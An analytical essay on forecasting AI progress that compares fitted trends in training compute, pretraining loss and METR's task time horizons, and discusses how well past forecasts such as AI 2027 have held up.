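Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Using only the 31 systems from the period OpenAI had studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2, which was close to OpenAI's own estimate. When they extended the data to February 2022, the estimate rose to 5.7 months.

They think OpenAI had mixed two trends. In late 2015, a few companies began to spend far more on individual projects than anyone had before, and their systems used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. A line fitted across that jump is too steep. Suppose the compute used by ordinary systems doubles every six months, or ten times in five years. If the last systems in that period also use 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, that adds 6.6 doublings. A line from the first system to the last then has a doubling time of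 3.6 months, even if neither group is growing that fast.

The table gives the results for each group, along with the growth that each rate would produce over five years.

| Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Five-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 7-fold |
| Ordinary, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 1,500-fold |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 67-fold |

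The bottom row matters most for forecasting the largest models, but it is based on only 16 systems. Its interval corresponds to five-year growth of between 11-fold and about 220-fold.

The single-trend explanation requires typical compute to have fallen by 95% overnight. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted one line to all the systems up to December 2017, it ended at about 10²¹ operations, but the line for the following years started at 5 × 10¹⁹. A changing mix of large and ordinary systems explains the drop more naturally. However, the researchers picked out the large-scale systems by eye before choosing a numerical threshold to match, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction. Other reasonable thresholds made little difference to the doubling times.

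Their data also include a trend that fit well but didn't last. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for 95% of the variation in compute among the seven large-scale systems from late 2015 to December 2017. Their compute doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.5. Over the next four years, large-scale compute doubled every 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6, which doesn't overlap the earlier one. Extending the early line from December 2017 to February 2022 gives growth of about 100,000-fold, compared with about 50-fold at the later rate.

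(These figures come from published systems, and companies may have kept some large ones secret. Sevilla and colleagues also warn against fitting trends to record-setters alone, because a few outliers can dominate the result.)

### Forecasting from limits

Instead of asking how long a trend has lasted, a forecaster can ask what it would eventually run out of. Training needs money, chips, electricity and data. If a run now uses an amount R of some resource, and at most M will be available, the trend can continue for at most

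log₂(M/R) × the doubling time of R.

Exponential growth can reach a seemingly distant limit within a few years. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. It noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, that takes five years, or just under six if the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years. The trend would therefore have reached OpenAI's absolute limit by about 2024.

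Two months after OpenAI's report, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) considered what would happen if experiments kept growing this fast. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated training costs at the 3.4-month rate. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, Lohn and Musser concluded that the growth was unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

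GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. The table shows roughly when a single training run would reach the absurd cost of $30 trillion, about as much as the US produces in a year.

| Doubling time of compute | If computing costs stay the same | If they halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | late 2026 | late 2027 |
| 5.7 months | 2031 | 2034 |
| 9.9 months | 2039 | 2052 |

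At the rate measured in 2018, one training run would now cost as much as the United States produces in a year, about $30 trillion. Nobody has spent close to that. Costs would also reach that limit eventually at the slower rates, so we can't conclude from this that those rates are correct. The date when costs reach a distant limit depends more on the growth rate than on the limit itself. Doubling the limit to $60 trillion adds only 3.4 months at the fastest rate.

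Electricity sets a similar limit. The average power of a training run is the number of operations divided by the run's length and by the number of operations per unit of energy. Suppose compute doubles every six months, chips become twice as efficient every two years, and runs stay the same length. The power needed for a run then doubles every eight months. Starting from 100 megawatts, it would reach a gigawatt in a little over two years and about 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States, in about eight. Doubling the length of the run would postpone the limit by only eight months.

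A shortage of data would limit compute less directly. If compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, and developers increase both by the same factor, ten times as much text allows 100 times as much compute. That is enough for a little over three years of growth if compute doubles every six months. Developers could also repeat text, generate more artificially or build larger models without more data, so running out of new text needn't stop the trend at once.

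All these calculations give a latest possible date, and a trend can end much sooner. Growth in the largest published training runs stalled after AlphaGo Zero, which cost an estimated $35 million, tens of thousands of times less than the world's annual hardware budget. The first limit was probably how much companies were willing to spend, or the difficulty of spending it effectively.

Sevilla and colleagues list some possible reasons for the slower growth of large-scale systems. A global chip shortage began in 2020, during which graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times their recommended price. Engineers had to split huge models across many chips, and mistakes could be too expensive to fix. GPT-3's developers found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they couldn't afford to train the model again. Budgets may also have limited growth. OpenAI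 had $500 million of computing credits from Microsoft, about 109 times GPT-3's estimated cost. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months and computing had not become cheaper, a single training run would have used up all those credits within two years.

AI may keep improving even if compute is limited. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With the same compute, they found efficiency gains of 12.0-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better models. If these gains multiply, they are equivalent to about 44 times as much compute, or one doubling every 13 months. However, the largest models in this test used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than the largest systems of 2022. Applying the result to those systems means extrapolating across scale, which may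 be as risky as extrapolating across time.

### From compute to training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which is one result of the compute that developers put into it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure loss, they show the model new text and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

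Loss matters to forecasters because it has followed compute in a regular way. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the finding that loss falls as a power law when developers increase model size, data and compute. For compute C, the simplest version is

L = A·C^(−α), and so ln L = ln A − α ln C,

a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

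Forecasters can also use the scaling law to predict loss from a forecast of compute. If compute grows exponentially, loss falls by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets slightly smaller each year. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, compute may have started to grow faster, developers may have found better methods or data, or the measurement may have changed.

### The acceleration of 2026

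In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

According to overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches 50%.

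*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. Before that date, loss fell by 0.022 per year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the fall is large and all the models predicted the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult passage would have affected all of them. However, the steep line covers only nine months, and its starting date was chosen from the data, which can exaggerate a break.

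The earlier, slower rate is a poor baseline, though, because it averages one large step and a long flat stretch. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.08 in three and a half years, and GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by that much. Loss then changed little for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. So OpenAI could build a better predictor well before the supposed break, at least by making the model bigger.

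Some of the flat stretch might not be real. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a passage of 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 91. If the new system divides the same passage into 95 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 91, but its average rises to 0.96. This increase would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the later acceleration look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

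The choice of test material could also matter, because loss on code might fall faster than loss on other text if OpenAI added more code to its training data. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the recent models used more compute or used it better.

### Catching up or speeding up?

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use much more compute in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers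 a better one.

It fits the flat stretch and the timing of the break well. It also implies that extending the steep line would give a poor forecast, because two years of delayed improvements can arrive only once. Over the whole record, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. The next table shows how long loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at each rate.

| Period used to estimate the rate | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
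|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Whole record | about 0.06 | about 1 year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is probably the most sensible of the three. The bottom row would be better if the faster pace had a lasting cause, such as AI systems that contribute more and more to research. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss record fits both explanations. Another year of data would help a lot to tell them apart, because the pace should slow if it came from catching up and continue if it has a lasting cause.

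Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. Text is never completely predictable, so there must be a floor above zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of the problems with using loss to set limits. Suppose the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took 100 times as much compute. Power laws with different floors can match both values exactly but predict different losses after another 100-fold increase. The predicted loss is 0.63 with no floor, 0.68 with a floor of 0.6, and 0.72 with a floor of 0.7. With a floor of 0.7, the loss would never reach the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

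Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to Pachocki and stressed that loss doesn't measure this stage. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

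Conversely, the trend in OpenAI's loss has a break that does not appear in two capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. This is only a hypothesis so far, but forecasters can't simply convert a trend in loss into a trend in what AI will be able to do.

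## AI task lengths: the fitted trends and what followed

METR's time horizon measures what AI can do more directly than training loss does, because it is based on tasks that models attempt. METR's researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* partly because no ordinary benchmark could usefully compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From test results to a trend

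To find out how long a task takes a person, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and calculates the geometric mean of their successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

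p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 56-minute tasks and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes, so β is roughly 1. It would therefore complete about two thirds of 28-minute tasks and one third of tasks of nearly two hours.

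To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of time horizon against release date for models that were the best available when they came out, then fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The fit treats each time horizon as exactly known, although some are very uncertain. For example, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025, was 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 21 hours.

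### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

METR's seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025. Its fit to only the 2024 and 2025 models gave about four months, but that estimate used just six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, revised the measurements. METR expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It retested 14 of its 33 models and kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

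Much of that fall came from changing the test. On the new tasks, the estimate for the original GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out about 29 months apart, so a line between them has a doubling time of 6.2 months on the old tasks and 4.9 months on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers the new set better overall.

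In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table shows how long task lengths would take to grow from one hour to a working month (167 hours, or 7.4 doublings) under each estimate.

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Wait from 1 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 52 months |
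| March 2025 | 2024–2025 | about 4 months | 30 months |
| January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 6.5 months | 48 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 32 months |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 21 months |
| November 2026 | current trend | 3.6 months | 27 months |

The January 2026 rows come from the same revision, yet the wait in one is more than twice as long as in another. The choice of starting date matters more here than the choice of tasks or uncertainty about how long people take to complete them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

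Much of the increase needed to reach a time horizon of one working month has already happened. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Reaching a working month would take another 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in about September 2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, it would happen by mid-2028, the early end of METR's original 80% interval.

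### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fitted the same data at least as well. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had reported an inflection far in the future.

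The logistic curve typically missed by about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR had minimized errors in the logarithm, which meas ​ures proportional misses. Measured in minutes, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 40 times as much to the squared error as predicting twice the correct value for GPT-4. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on models from late 2024 onwards, whose time horizons rose in a nearly straight line when plotted in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

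A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for models from around June 2025 were between about 90 and 110 minutes, so an inflection point around that date implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

This particular plateau, at about 200 minutes, did not happen. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the interval included 200 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The revised tasks had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about 5.2 hours, still just below the Opus 4.6 interval. The 27-hour figure for November 2026 is about eight times the original ceiling.

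Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which AI progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other's effects. One is the base model, and the other is reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The time horizon is then

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve. In the fitted model, the base technology passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026.

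They support this idea with a theorem about a simpler case, the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and α is at least 2. Before time 0, every factor is growing almost exponentially, so the product grows like e^(kx). Between time 0 and kα, the factors level off one at a time. The product is then roughly

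exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

and differentiating its logarithm gives a growth rate of k − x/α. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as each one levels off. After time kα, f lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. This is a version of the stacked S-curves that can make long-run growth look exponential.

However, the theorem fits the record badly. The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, so the logarithm of a product of them does too. Growth in this model can therefore only slow down on a logarithmic scale, whereas growth in time horizons has sped up. The fitted model, which the theorem doesn't cover, allows growth to speed up because of the 1 in its formula. While reasoning is weak, the factor in brackets stays close to 1 and contributes almost no growth, and it contributes more as reasoning improves.

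The two-technology model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the exponential would have reached roughly five hours. The real figure was probably well above both forecasts by then, since Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February.

This doesn't rule out a plateau at a higher level. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their best point, which still holds, is that extending the trend assumes breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming.

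### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the opposite assumption popular. Its timeline model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time D, the total time for all of them is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D.

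So the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times as long as the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes four months, this happens in 40 months. The curve is a hyperbola of the kind von Foerster fitted to world population, h = C/(T − t)ᵏ, but with k about 6.6 instead of 0.99.

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. It would mean only that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, much as a company or a research field can often keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason to expect something like this. Several people can hardly split an hour of debugging, but a project that takes a person months breaks down fairly naturally into smaller pieces. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be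 able to do almost anything. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take a person two months.

None of this explains why the reduction should be 10%. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the AI 2027 model, objecting that little evidence supported that specific curve, that the curve matched METR's older measurements poorly, and that the forecast hardly depended on what AI could currently do.

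The last objection follows from the formula, because the date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends on the current doubling time and not on the current time horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Getting from one hour to a working month then takes 22 months. If AI could only do tasks of 3.6 seconds, a thousandth as long, it would take 34 months. The ten extra doublings add only a year, compared with 40 months under ordinary exponential growth. Errors in measuring the current time horizon therefore hardly affect the forecast, but neither does evidence about what it is.

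AI 2027's forecasters accepted some of the criticism and corrected the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with a new model, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was a few years later than the old model's. During 2026 they gave the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Measured against the resources going into AI, the growth in this speedup looked closer to exponential than the growth in time horizons.

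The data are still insufficient to determine whether doubling times are getting shorter. The next table compares two curves that start at one hour in March 2025 and nearly meet again 20 months later. In between, they differ by at most about 20%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for any one model.

| | Doubling every 4.2 months | First doubling 5 months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
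| November 2026 | 27 hours | 29 hours |
| Reaches 167 hours | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| Reaches 125 working years | June 2031 | September 2028 |
| Reaches infinity | never | May 2029 |

A more thorough analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion using the results for individual tasks. It used a statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the time people need to complete a task, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Four curves for the growth of ability, including one with a ceiling, fitted the data about equally well.

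Under the exponential, which had a doubling time of 4.3 months, AI would complete 125-year tasks in July 2032 (95% interval June 2031 to October 2033). Under a quadratic curve that speeds up, it would do so in December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032). The two intervals barely overlap, and each was calculated as if its own curve were right. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached tasks that long. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, starting with a rough guess at the date, which the data hardly changed.

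### METR's case for the exponential

METR chose the exponential mainly because it fitted the data for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the logistic because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. Ge and colleagues' ceiling, which did not hold for long, supports this second concern. The sensitivity to early data is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it is hardly evidence that no ceiling exists.

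METR's comparison also ended before the release of most of the models that made the faster rate hard to dismiss. In the January 2026 revision, the doubling time is 6.5 months when fitted to the whole record and 2.9 months when fitted to the models since 2024. The record now looks more like two exponential trends than one, and a forecaster who extends the second has to assume that the growth rate won't change again.

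According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total only while its share is small. Suppose it makes up 5% of spending on training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share would be 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three, and it could then grow hardly any faster than the total. The slowdown hadn't clearly arrived by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

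### Scoring the forecasts

Twenty months is long enough to tell some of these curves apart. The table shows each curve's prediction for November 2026. All but the logistic start at one hour in March 2025.

| Curve | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic with its inflection in June 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | 48 hours |
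| First doubling 4 months, each 10% shorter | 96 hours |
| Measured, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

The four-month doubling, which METR's researchers had little confidence in, gave the closest forecast. The forecast from the long record was too low by a factor of almost four. Booth and colleagues likewise found that the shortest windows gave the best mortality forecasts, but each result comes from a single stretch of time. The AI result also compares different sets of tasks. On METR's revised tasks, the two GPT-4 models' estimates fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so an error of a factor of two in the last row wouldn't be surprising. With an error that large, the seven-month trend would still have been too low, but the 48-hour forecast could have been right.

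On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The longest was then about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

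Seven weeks later, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

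The original forecast has done better so far. Its median was 24 hours, close to the measured 27. At the current rate, the measurement would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within Cotra's central range. For the revised guess to be right, the measurement would have to double almost twice more in under six weeks.

But the new tasks make this verdict uncertain. Taken at face value, growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is a doubling about every eight months, less than half as fast as the trend METR reported along with the 27 hours. Either the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, as its interval allows, or the new tasks give lower results than the old ones would. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, Cotra's revision may have been less wrong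 than it looks.

Assessments of AI 2027 differ widely depending on what they measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on their in-house work. At an 80% success rate, AI 2027's task lengths were more than 110 times those the companies' models managed. Naam also used benchmark scores to estimate a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's in-house work and nine for Google's. Part of this gap concerns what a time horizon measures rather than how fast it grows. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looked at how much AI was speeding up AI research and judged the world to be several months ahead of the scenario.

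### Has the rate itself changed?

Time horizons are measured on one organization's tasks, so a second measure helps show whether progress sped up. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Steady progress appears on this index as a straight line, not an exponential curve.

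Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The acceleration may therefore have been limited to certain kinds of tasks, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably.

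The strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the index and included unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

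This result surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

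A single jump could also explain part of the increase. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than its previous best, Opus. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fit quite well. METR's trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace was about 15 and dprkay's later pace about 25. For a one-year forecast, the difference between METR's trend and dprkay's is small. If the jump were the only change, growth would now be back at about 15 points a year, but METR argues against that in its report.

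Public time horizons show a much smaller change. Assuming each point on the index multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would cut an earlier doubling time of 4.3 months to about 2.3 months, and progress at 1.4 times the old rate would cut it to about 3.1. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, which is no speed-up from the 2.9 months it had found for models since 2024. Unreleased models and the new tasks could each explain some of the gap. It would therefore be premature to halve the doubling time in a forecast because of the Anthropic result.

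Whether the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

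Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds.

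Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that progress without more computing power would then take nine times as much work. Cotra allowed for a range of four to nine times, and raised the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to that estimate, though people aren't very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

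Doubling times could shrink because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the same calculation, however, each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Doubling times keep shrinking only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and a year of scores from one company is too short a record to show that it does.

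## AI task lengths: whether the measure keeps its meaning

Anyone who extends the trend in time horizons assumes that each doubling represents about the same amount of progress. If going from 100 hours to 200 is harder than going from one hour to two, a line through the early doublings will give the wrong dates for the later ones, however well it fits. Forecasters rely heavily on this assumption. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

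### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Difficulty should then rise by the same amount from 3 minutes to 30 as from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the straight line with a curve, the same for every model, that could rise faster in some places than in others.

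The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so on average a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest. The flexible curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the most capable models the two methods gave nearly the same results.

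Going from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks takes 3.9 doublings of task length. If tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI models, a slightly better model can gain most of those doublings at once, and a forecaster who counts doublings may mistake a small improvement for a large one.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their analysis also gives each model an ability score, and these scores, rescaled to match METR's chart, almost exactly reproduce METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line cuts across the flat stretch, so its estimates may track general ability on these tasks better than they track the actual length of the tasks a model can do.

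The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI should take a year to get from 30-hour tasks to 300-hour tasks. If difficulty is flat over that range, a single new model might cover most of it. If difficulty rises twice as steeply as before, the same pace of improvement would take two years. We can't tell from results on shorter tasks which will happen. Cotra's argument that long projects mostly break down into shorter pieces is a reason to expect difficulty to stay flat.

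In some kinds of work, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, whether the task is short or long. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where the time people needed had little to do with whether AI succeeded. Another team found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### How long a task takes a person

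Even where human time is a good guide, METR knows it only roughly. People typically made about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had too few valid successes.

In the November 2026 reanalysis that found doubling times to be robust, ErnestScribbler also measured how much the time horizons themselves could shift. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by a little over four months if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

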